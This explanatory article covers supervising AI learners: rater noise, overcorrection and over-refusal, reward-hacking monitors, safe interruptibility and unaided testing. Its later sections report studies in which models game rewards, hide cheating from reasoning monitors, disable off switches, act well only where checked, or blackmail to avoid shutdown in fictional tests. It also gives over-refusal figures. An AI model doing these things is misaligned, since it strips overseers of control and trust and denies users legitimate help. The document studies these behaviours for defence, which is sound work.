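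Recent measurements of agreement vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. By the formula, 80% agreement corresponds to a C of about 0.89. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. On average, two raters therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. Agreement is harder with more labels, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

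In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't prove that they are better judges than people.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were consistent in 74% of comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the researchers considered the weaker preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the stronger ones.

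Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference at all. People with no opinion may respond because the task requires an answer. Others form an opinion on the spot, and it changes with the wording or the order of the options. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings also shifted in a consistent direction, which should not have happened if inconsistency were only random error. The result doesn't establish which verdicts were correct, and filtering could also remove people whose views are unusual or still forming.

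### What wrong labels do to a language model

To measure the damage from wrong labels, researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports how often the trained model beat the one it started from. These are the figures for one of two base models:

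| Data and method | No swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Conversations, Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, Dr.DPO | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

With 40% of the pairs swapped, plain DPO still improved on the starting model because most labels were still correct. Dr.DPO, a version designed to tolerate noise, lost much less performance. *CompassDPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety data with up to 30% of labels swapped.

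*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the harm from wrong labels more directly, by comparing models trained on partly swapped labels with a model trained on the original ones. Plain DPO won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of labels had been swapped and 34.5% when 30% had been, where 50% would mean no harm. The figures are averages over three training runs, using 2,000 prompts and a reward model as the judge. The paper's own method won 53% to 55% and did best with the most swaps. It probably has some advantage besides undoing the swaps, since undoing them perfectly would only return the score to 50%.

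If a team knows the share of wrong labels, ε, it can correct for them on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which "loss" measures how badly the model fits a label:

**corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2ε)**

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), and the model's loss is 0.3 for the true label and 1.3 for the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.03 when the recorded label is right and 1.63 when it is wrong. The average of these, weighted by 80% and 20%, is 0.3, the loss for the true label. As ε approaches 0.5, where the labels contain no information, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies chance variation.

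This correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is probably not true of real labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore studied errors that depend on features such as an answer's length, and plain DPO was again among the methods most sensitive to them. If raters make mistakes mainly when the worse answer is longer, correcting for an average error rate leaves much of the preference for length in place.

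*RLTHF* (2025) examined real human labels. The researchers reversed those that a model classified as wrong, which were 25% of the labels in a conversation dataset and 20% in a summary dataset. Training on the altered labels gave better results for both datasets. This suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced, though some of the reversed labels may have been genuine minority preferences.

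### Checks a supervisor can run

1. **Repeat some items.** Show raters a few old comparisons again after several days and calculate how often they agree with themselves. The agreement formula turns this into a rough estimate of C, but the estimate will be too high if people repeat the same mistakes.
2. **Change the order and wording.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both. Someone who picks the left-hand answer before and after the two answers swap places is responding to position.
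3. **Give some items to several people.** Compare their agreement with what guessing would produce, then ask them to explain the items that divided them. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Each can be perfectly consistent, so repeated items won't reveal the problem, but clearer instructions may fix it.
4. **Test for drift with fixed recordings.** Mix clips with agreed answers into every session. Use old recordings instead of the learner's latest behaviour, because people expect more as a learner improves. With 50 clips per session, a fall from 90% to 80% correct could easily be chance, but with 200 it probably isn't.
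5. **Set traps for shared bias.** Include pairs in which the worse answer is longer, more confident or more flattering, and have an expert establish the right answer independently.
6. **Record whether anyone is watching.** A separate key for "no opinion" also helps to distinguish a deliberate silence from an absent supervisor.
7. **Swap another 10% of the labels and retrain a small model.** If its performance hardly changes, cleaner labels may not be worth the cost.

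## Avoiding overcorrection

Some variation in a learner's results comes from chance, and a supervisor who tries to correct that variation makes the results more erratic. Supervisors can also overcorrect by responding too strongly to a real fault, or by removing its visible sign without fixing the cause.

### Correcting for chance

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated the first problem with a funnel. An operator drops marbles through it onto a target, and they scatter even when the funnel stays still. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* shows that the landing points have a variance of σ² if the operator leaves the funnel alone, and twice that if the operator moves it after every drop to cancel the last error in full. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* calls this "tampering", meaning harmful changes made in reaction to chance events.

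Partial corrections do less damage. Let m be the distance between the funnel's aim and the target, and e the chance scatter of one drop, so that the marble misses by m + e. The operator then moves the funnel by K times the miss, where K is the gain:

**next m = m − K × (m + e) = (1 − K) × m − K × e**

Each correction shrinks the old aiming error and adds a new one that comes purely from chance. After many drops, the two effects balance. The variance of the aim, V, then satisfies V = (1 − K)²V + K²σ², which gives V = Kσ² ÷ (2 − K). Adding the scatter of the drop itself gives the total:

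**variance with corrections = 2σ² ÷ (2 − K)**

The table compares this cost with how quickly each gain would remove a real aiming error.

| Gain (K) | Variance compared with no corrections | Corrections needed to remove 90% of a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

A gain of 0.2 adds only 11% to the variance but takes 11 corrections to remove most of a real error. The operator can do about as well by waiting for ten drops and then correcting their average error in full. This adds 10% to the variance, and a real error is almost gone after the ten drops.

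In another of Deming's strategies, the operator aims each drop at the spot where the last marble landed. Every chance error then carries over to all later drops, and by the 100th drop the marble typically lands ten times as far from the target as on the first. A team does something similar if it judges each new version of a model only against the previous version. Testing every version on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers prevents this drift.

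### Judging a fix after a bad result

Chance can also make a useless correction look successful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled telling flight instructors in the Israeli air force that praise works better than punishment. An experienced instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised a good manoeuvre and better after he shouted at them for a bad one.

The instructor had observed correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. An unusually bad manoeuvre tends to involve bad luck, which seldom repeats, so the next one is usually better whatever the instructor does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To demonstrate this, Kahneman had the instructors throw coins at a target behind their backs, with no feedback. Those who did best on the first throw mostly did worse on the second, and those who did worst mostly improved.

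The same thing happens with checkpoints, the saved versions of a learner. Suppose 20 checkpoints would all succeed at 70% of tasks in the long run, and a team tests each on 100 tasks. The scores will have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the worst will typically be about 61%. If the team changes the reward in response to that low score and the change has no effect, the next checkpoint will still score about 70% on average, which will look like an improvement of about nine points.

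Checkpoints usually differ in real ability too, so only part of a bad score is luck:

**expected gap on a retest = share of the variance that is real × observed gap**

If half the variance in scores between checkpoints reflects real differences, a checkpoint that scores ten points below average should score about five below on a retest. The team should therefore retest a bad checkpoint on new tasks before changing anything. If the fault persists, the team can train two copies from that checkpoint, one with the change and one without, and repeat this with different random seeds. With 100 test tasks per copy, the difference in score between two equally good copies has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so even a ten-point gain could be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation is about two points.

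### When safety training causes too many refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but if they overdo this training, the models also refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains a violent word. A model that refuses this question has learned to react to surface features that harmful and harmless requests share.

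Researchers have measured overcorrection for several years. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes an early test, XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024 and researchers still use. Some of its prompts sound risky but are harmless.

The best commercial models now rarely refuse harmless requests, but the rate hasn't fallen with every new model. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, it was 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a 2026 rate of 0.04% for that model on requests with plenty of context. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in a set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported one of the lowest rates of excessive refusal among recent models,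 so better protection doesn't always mean more needless refusals.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show what a much stronger correction can do. The researchers, at the AI company Goodfire, trained small language models to give fewer harmful answers. These are their results for one of them, Mistral-7B:

| Training | Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered, set used to choose the version | Safe prompts answered, new set |
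|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| DPO, on preferences from an automatic judge | 0.25 | 92% | 91% |
| Penalty applied directly to internal activity | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward based on a frozen copy's internal activity | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

The last method almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused a third of the new safe prompts, up from 9%. The researchers describe the side effect as "a few more refusals", which seems too mild for this model. For a version of Llama-3-8B, refusals rose less, from 11% to 19%. The first set of safe prompts understates the increase in refusals because the researchers used it to choose which checkpoint to report, accepting any that answered at least 80% of the prompts. They also ran each setting only once.

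A rise in needless refusals isn't necessarily an overcorrection. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Stricter training raises the share of harmful requests it refuses from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 0.1% to 0.3%. It then refuses 40 more harmful requests and about 2,000 more harmless ones. This would be a poor trade if the harmful requests were for mild insults, but could be a good one if they were for help with weapons. Anthropic made such a choice for Claude Fable 5.1 when it gave the separate classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests a wider safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless uses.

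Better training examples can reduce the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes training models on harmless requests that contain the same trigger words as harmful ones, such as "inject" and "drop" in questions about databases. Models trained on ordinary harmless examples still refused too often. With the matched examples, they refused far fewer harmless requests, even with much less data, because they had to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of request.

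### Did OpenAI overcorrect ChatGPT's tone?

ChatGPT's tone changed several times in 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, after several changes had together weakened the main reward signal. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users called cold. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after saying it would retire its older models. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases like "good question" more often.

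This looks like a feedback loop with too high a gain, in which OpenAI replaced a model that was too flattering with one that was too cold, then went partway back. OpenAI said it made the update because GPT-5 had felt too formal to users, which supports the idea that the tone had missed its target.

But the evidence doesn't show that a correction for flattery caused the miss. GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and users also complained about its short answers, which have little to do with flattery. Some were upset at losing a model they had become attached to. The people who complained may not have been typical either, and Tangermann quotes a user who described ChatGPT's online forum as deeply divided over what GPT-5 should be like.

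Flattery and warmth may be separate qualities. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery after the update that made GPT-5 warmer. If the two are separate, GPT-5 could have been too cold without overcorrecting for flattery. But Tangermann points out that OpenAI didn't explain how praising a user's question differs from flattering the user.

The evidence therefore shows only the order of events. Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require scoring every version for flattery and warmth on the same prompts, and comparing GPT-5 with a copy trained without any measures against flattery. A team that tests only for flattery won't notice when its model becomes cold. Likewise, a team that corrects a falling editing rate like Composer's has to watch for too much editing.

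### Penalising what a model writes about cheating

A correction can appear to work perfectly when it has only removed the evidence of a fault. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that wrote out its reasoning while working on programming tasks. When it cheated, it often wrote plainly that it intended to. A second language model that was given both this reasoning and the model's actions caught much more cheating than one given only the actions.

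The researchers then lowered the reward whenever a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected an intention to cheat. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

A simple formula shows why this can happen:

**detected cheating = rate of cheating × share of cheating that the monitor detects**

The penalty depends only on detected cheating, so training can reduce it by making the model cheat less or by making its cheating harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it detects cheating on 36% of all tasks. After training, the model cheats on 20% of tasks and the monitor catches 5% of those cases, so it detects cheating on 1% of all tasks. Detected cheating has fallen by 97%, but actual cheating has only halved, and the monitor is no longer useful to the supervisor.

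In this experiment, the monitor saw only the written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions would probably have caught some of the hidden cheating, but actions become harder to check as tasks get more complex. Removing the cause of the cheating worked better. Twice, the model found a loophole that affected nearly all its training tasks, and the cheating rate dropped sharply once staff fixed it.

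OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), but it later applied some by accident. Its 2026 report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models, though the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In a review of the report, Redwood Research agreed that the evidence rules out a huge and easily measured effect. But it argued that serious damage remains possible, because an effect on the grades too weak for OpenAI's tests to detect could still have taught the models to hide their reasoning.

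### Using a model's internal signals as a reward

Fel and colleagues tried penalising a model's internal activity associated with cheating, rather than its written reasoning. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model was told only a range that contained the target. A file held the exact target, but the instructions said not to open it. The model could succeed without the file because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

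For each attempt, the researchers measured how strongly the model's internal activity matched a pattern linked to cheating. They compared this score with those of other attempts at the same puzzle and subtracted a multiple of the difference from the reward. Each method had three training runs:

- **Ordinary training:** The share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.
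- **Penalty based on a random internal pattern:** The results were the same as with ordinary training.
- **Removal of attempts that opened the file:** This prevented cheating in only one of the three runs. A team that had tried only the lucky run would have thought the problem solved.
- **Penalty based on the cheating pattern:** Cheating fell almost to zero, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

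The effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had never trained on. The original model opened a forbidden answer file in 30% of them. After ordinary training on arithmetic, it did so in 99%, and after training with the penalty, it did so in at most 0.4%.

The monitor's accuracy after training depended on how the researchers applied the penalty. When the monitor's score affected only the reward, training made high-scoring attempts less likely, and the original monitor still identified 87–90% of examples correctly. In another version, training could also lower the score by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, without necessarily changing its behavior. The original monitor's accuracy then fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a newly fitted monitor was 97–98% accurate.

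These tests used recorded attempts by the original model, so they don't show whether the monitor would have recognised a new way of cheating.

Refitting a filter too often can also hide a fault without removing it. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed every trace of an unwanted feature that a simple monitor could detect, then let training continue. When they did this at intervals of 20 steps or more, the feature returned and the simple monitor could detect it. At intervals of ten steps or fewer, the simple monitor found almost nothing, but the network still relied on the feature: it was 80% accurate, and could have reached only 65% without it. A more complex monitor could still detect the feature almost perfectly. These results come from a single run.

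The arithmetic results are more encouraging than OpenAI's, but the experiments are too different to compare directly. Opening a forbidden file is easy to verify, so the researchers could measure cheating without relying on their monitor. The puzzles also had a simple honest solution that earned full reward. A model with no honest way to succeed would have more to gain from finding a form of cheating that the monitor misses.

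The tested models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems, according to Harry Booth's TIME report *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether monitors would remain as reliable in the largest models. Booth also notes that Goodfire makes money by renting out tools for studying models' internal activity, which gives it a commercial interest in the method.

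### Small steps and thresholds

As the funnel shows, smaller corrections add less variation but leave real faults in place for longer. Factory engineers face a similar choice, and *A variance-constrained proportional-integral feedback controller that tunes itself* describes their trade-off between variation in the product and variation in the adjustments.

Small steps also slow useful learning. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, preference data made a model more sycophantic while improving its general abilities. A lower learning rate reduced the sycophancy, but the model also learned less from the data. Penalising the influence of sycophancy on the model's choices kept most of the benefit, because it corrected only the unwanted part of the learning.

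A supervisor can also wait to act until chance is an unlikely explanation for a result. A common threshold is a gap of three standard deviations from the expected score. For the checkpoints that succeed at 70% of 100 tasks, this means acting only when a score falls below about 56%. Chance alone would produce such a score about once in several hundred tests.

However, if the true success rate fell to 60%, each test would have only about a one in four chance of crossing this threshold. With 400 tasks per test, the threshold would rise to 63%, and a single test would detect the same fall about 90% of the time. A stricter threshold therefore requires more testing, or faults will persist. This rule applies to scores that vary from test to test. Waiting for a pattern would be unwise after a serious event, such as a learner breaking out of its test environment.

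### Limiting how far the policy can move

Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from an earlier version, called the reference policy:

**objective = average reward − β × KL**

**KL = average of ln(new probability of an answer ÷ reference probability of that answer)**

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The average is over the new policy's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

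In the earlier business-plan example, two small changes to the reward made a flattering answer score 0.01 higher than a candid one. Suppose the reference policy flatters 20% of the time. Without a penalty, enough training could raise this to nearly 100%. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, so the best policy flatters about 22% of the time. That rate would be about 40% with β at 0.01 and nearly 100% with β at 0.001.

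The KL penalty discourages harmful and useful changes alike. If the 0.01 lead had belonged to a better answer that the model rarely gave, the penalty would have held back an improvement.

A KL penalty also offers little protection against a loophole with a very large reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times. A model that gives it every time has a KL of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the penalty is about 1.4 with β at 0.1. If the answer exploits a fault in the reward and scores 2 more than any other, always giving it still increases the reward after the penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites a paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso on this weakness, which arises when extreme errors in the reward are too common.

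Fel and colleagues used a KL penalty when they trained models to be less harmful. In long runs, the models still ended up giving moralising lectures or repeated refusals, which scored well because they contained little harm. Developers therefore need to check the answers as well as the scores, and stop training when the answers get worse.

### Going back to a saved version

If a correction overshoots, a second one in the opposite direction may overshoot too. Restoring a saved checkpoint avoids this risk, because the team already knows how that version behaves. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in April 2025. In August, it took the milder step of giving paying subscribers access to the old model while it adjusted the new one.

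A rollback throws away everything useful the learner has gained since the checkpoint, along with the computing time. The team still needs to correct the original fault, preferably with a smaller correction. The team should make one change at a time, or it won't know which change helped.

Regression to the mean can also mislead a team that restores the checkpoint with the highest score. Of the 20 equally good checkpoints in the earlier example, the luckiest would typically score about 79%, then about 70% when tested again. It is safer to pick a checkpoint from before the fault appeared and retest it on new tasks.

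## Withdrawing supervision and testing the learner alone

Most learners eventually have to work without their supervisors. Before supervisors withdraw, they need to know how much of the success in training came from the learner rather than from their help. Many teams look at how often the supervisor still steps in, but that number can fall for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Why fewer interventions don't prove learning

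The usual measure is the intervention rate, the share of all steps that a person controls. Lin and colleagues calculated it this way for UniIntervene, and measured success separately, in 20 attempts per task after training. The intervention rate is a good guide to how much work the training makes for people. It is a weaker guide to skill, because it depends on the supervisor as well as the learner. If we count attempts instead of steps, and the supervisor steps in only when an attempt would otherwise fail, then:

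**takeover rate = share of attempts that would fail × share of those that the supervisor rescues**

Suppose a learner would fail in 60% of its attempts, an alert supervisor steps in on 90% of those failing attempts, and every rescue works. The takeover rate is then 54%. The table shows three ways the rate might fall over the next month. The tired supervisor in the table catches only half of the failures.

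| Situation | Attempts with a takeover | Success with the supervisor | Unaided success on the full range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 54% | 94% | 40% |
| Later: the learner has improved | 18% | 98% | 80% |
| Later: the cases have become easier | 18% | 98% | 40% |
| Later: the supervisor is tired | 30% | 70% | 40% |

Supervised figures alone look the same whether the learner has improved or its cases have become easier. If the supervisor is intervening less because of tiredness, that is easier to detect because the success rate also falls, unless the supervisor also scores the attempts and has become more lenient. For example, a slightly crooked plug may count as a failure in the first week and a success in the fourth.

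Real supervisors also step in when they don't need to. Many of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded were no better than the robot's own action, so a supervisor who became more patient could lower the intervention rate without any change in the robot.

A learner can have a low intervention rate and still depend completely on help. If the supervisor takes over for 5 of every 100 steps to line up the plug, the intervention rate is only 5%, but a learner that can't line up the plug will fail every time on its own.

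*ARMADA* (2025) reports that its robot system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system called Sirius. ARMADA had started with more interventions, partly because of the way it rewinds after a failure, so it had further to fall. The result suggests that one operator could look after more robots, but it is weaker evidence of how well each robot would perform alone.

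Automatic helpers like those in UniIntervene++ complicate the measure further, because they can replace a person's help without improving the policy. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested the policy at several points during training and recorded the share of time that the policy and each helper were in control.

### The unaided test

The most direct measure of learning is an unaided test, in which the learner performs the task with no supervisor able to step in. If that would be dangerous, someone can stand by with an emergency stop, but every use of it has to count as a failure.

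In *HiFun*, Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) tested robots with many-fingered hands on six tasks, such as using a power drill and pulling a tool through a narrow opening. They compared their system with HIL-SERL and let the operators of both intervene in the same way. After at most an hour of live training, each policy had 50 test attempts per task. On average, HiFun succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 13.7%.

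The HIL-SERL policies brought the arm into position in about 47% of attempts, but usually failed to make the contact that the task required. If a supervisor had supplied only that contact, the policy would have shown a modest intervention rate and many successes, even though it could rarely finish alone. HiFun's designers ran this comparison, and HIL-SERL has done far better on other tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other robots.

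Three operators trained and tested the HiFun policies, and their final success rates differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues limited training to an hour partly because operators' attention and timing vary.

A useful unaided test needs some preparation:

- **Choose the cases in advance.** They should cover the full range of the task, including awkward starting positions and situations that the learner has to recover from.
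- **Stop training during the test.** Otherwise the score describes several versions of the learner at once.
- **Fix the definition of success.** Someone who didn't train the learner should do the scoring, preferably without knowing which version is being tested.
- **Run enough attempts.** By the earlier rule of thumb, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. With 50 the limit is 6%, and it takes 300 to bring it down to 1%.

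### How interruptions distort learning

An unaided test may reveal that the supervisor's interruptions taught the learner the wrong thing. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route that pays 10 or a long one that pays 7. The short route crosses a yard where building work is under way, and half the time the supervisor has to stop the robot there, which ends the attempt with a reward of 0. If the robot treats these as ordinary failures, the short route is worth:

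**0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5**

The robot therefore learns to take the long route. When the building work ends and the supervisor leaves, it keeps taking that route and loses 3 on every trip.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot learns to prefer staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour instead of an event in the world.

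In the delivery example, the log then contains two different actions at the yard. "Carry on" always leads to 10, and "stop" always leads to 0. What the learner concludes from this log depends on how it estimates the value of arriving at the yard:

| Algorithm | What it assumes will happen at the yard | Value of the short route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | What actually happened, including the stops | 5 | Long |
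| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimated value | 10 | Short |
| Safe-Sarsa | The action that the learner itself would choose | 10 | Short |

(These figures leave out discounting and random exploration.) Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible, meaning interruptions don't permanently bias what they learn. They eventually act as if nobody will interrupt them again, so they learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for Q-learning, showed that ordinary Sarsa lacks the property, and designed Safe-Sarsa, a variant that has it.

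The software has to log the action the robot carried out. If it logs "carry on" when the supervisor made the robot stop, "carry on" appears to give a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Even Q-learning will then value the short route at 5.

The proofs also rest on several assumptions:

- The reward is correct.
- There is a finite number of situations, and the learner can get from any one to any other.
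- The learner keeps trying every action in every situation, though it explores less and less.
- Some attempts to interrupt have no effect, though the share that fail shrinks towards zero.

The last assumption is awkward for an emergency stop. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time it reached the yard, the robot would never learn what reward it would get for carrying on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot ignores a share c ÷ √n of interruptions on its nth visit to a situation, where c can be small but not zero. With c at 0.1, the robot would ignore 1% of stops on its hundredth visit. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when the robot is working beside a person. The proof also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't show how biased the learner will be after an ordinary training run.

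Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left scheduled interruptions for later work. A robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should learn to prepare for the shutdown, for example by putting down what it is carrying, rather than ignore it.

### When a learner should ignore an interruption

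Safe interruptibility is useful only when the interruption is unrelated to the quality of the behaviour. If the supervisor stops the robot because it drives dangerously in the yard, and the reward does not penalise this, a safely interruptible learner will keep choosing the dangerous route. This is why methods such as RLIF instead penalise the learner for behaviour that leads to a takeover.

A supervisor should record the reason for each intervention. An interruption for rain or building work should leave the value of the route unchanged, while one for dangerous driving should lead to a penalty.

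Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted attempts from the data is likely to introduce a bias. Deletion works in the delivery example, because the stops there are unrelated to how well the robot was driving, and the remaining attempts correctly give a reward of 10. But suppose there is no building work, half the attempts on the short route would fail without intervention, and the supervisor stops exactly those. The short route is then worth 5, but the remaining attempts still give a reward of 10, so the robot prefers it even though the long route is better.

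### Learners that adapt to being overruled

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose, for example because of a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

In the main experiment, a learner chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Either way, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns it 1 more reward. If it chooses reality, the supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the learner receives a penalty of 3.

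| Algorithm | Where it goes | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 3 |
| An honest policy (for comparison) | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 2 |

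(The paper calls its versions of Safe-Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa "Virtual" and "Empirical" Sarsa.) The results were the same in all 100 training runs.

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. This can produce a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks, even without a model of the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future interruptions but not for an interruption of its current action, so it goes where nobody checks. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa earn the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

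Ignoring changes to the learner's actions can also be harmful. In another test, the learner could press a button that disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But when the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random, Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa drank it and the other two did not. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa did so because they ignored the whisky's effect on their later actions.

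A learner should usually ignore a supervisor's stops but take into account damage it does to itself. A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by choosing which action to record. Q-learning ignores a modification if the designer records the action carried out, and takes it into account if the designer records the action the learner chose.

The outcome is less clear in larger systems. Luo and colleagues describe a value update for HIL-SERL that, like Safe-Sarsa's, uses the action the policy itself would choose next. This suggests that HIL-SERL has little incentive to avoid its operator. However, the proofs cover learners that store a separate estimate for every situation and action, whereas HIL-SERL uses a neural network, in which changing one estimate affects others.

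GRPO, the algorithm commonly used to train language models, compares the total rewards of whole attempts. In the delivery example, the short route would average 5, so GRPO would favour the long one. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Corrections that hold only where the supervisor gave them

A learner can pass an unaided test and still fail on tasks unlike the ones on which people corrected it. Anthropic found this with its Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that acted on their own with software tools. In fictional scenarios, Claude sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

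The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

Even a score near zero could mislead, because training on scenarios like those in the test made the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

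However, corrections can carry over to situations unlike the training examples. Another training set contained only chats in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. It included no tool use and had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios, yet it reduced misbehaviour in the tool-using test by as much. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the tests cover a limited set of scenarios.

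Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a fault can survive in the setting where the model learned it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. When they asked the model general questions with ordinary instructions, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the instructions told it to format its answers to the same questions as code, the rate was 22.3%.

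The researchers also tried correcting the fault afterwards by taking a model trained only on insecure code and training it on 10,000 examples of good chat. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the code format. The correction removed most of the misalignment in both settings, but a team that tested only with ordinary questions would have missed most of what remained.

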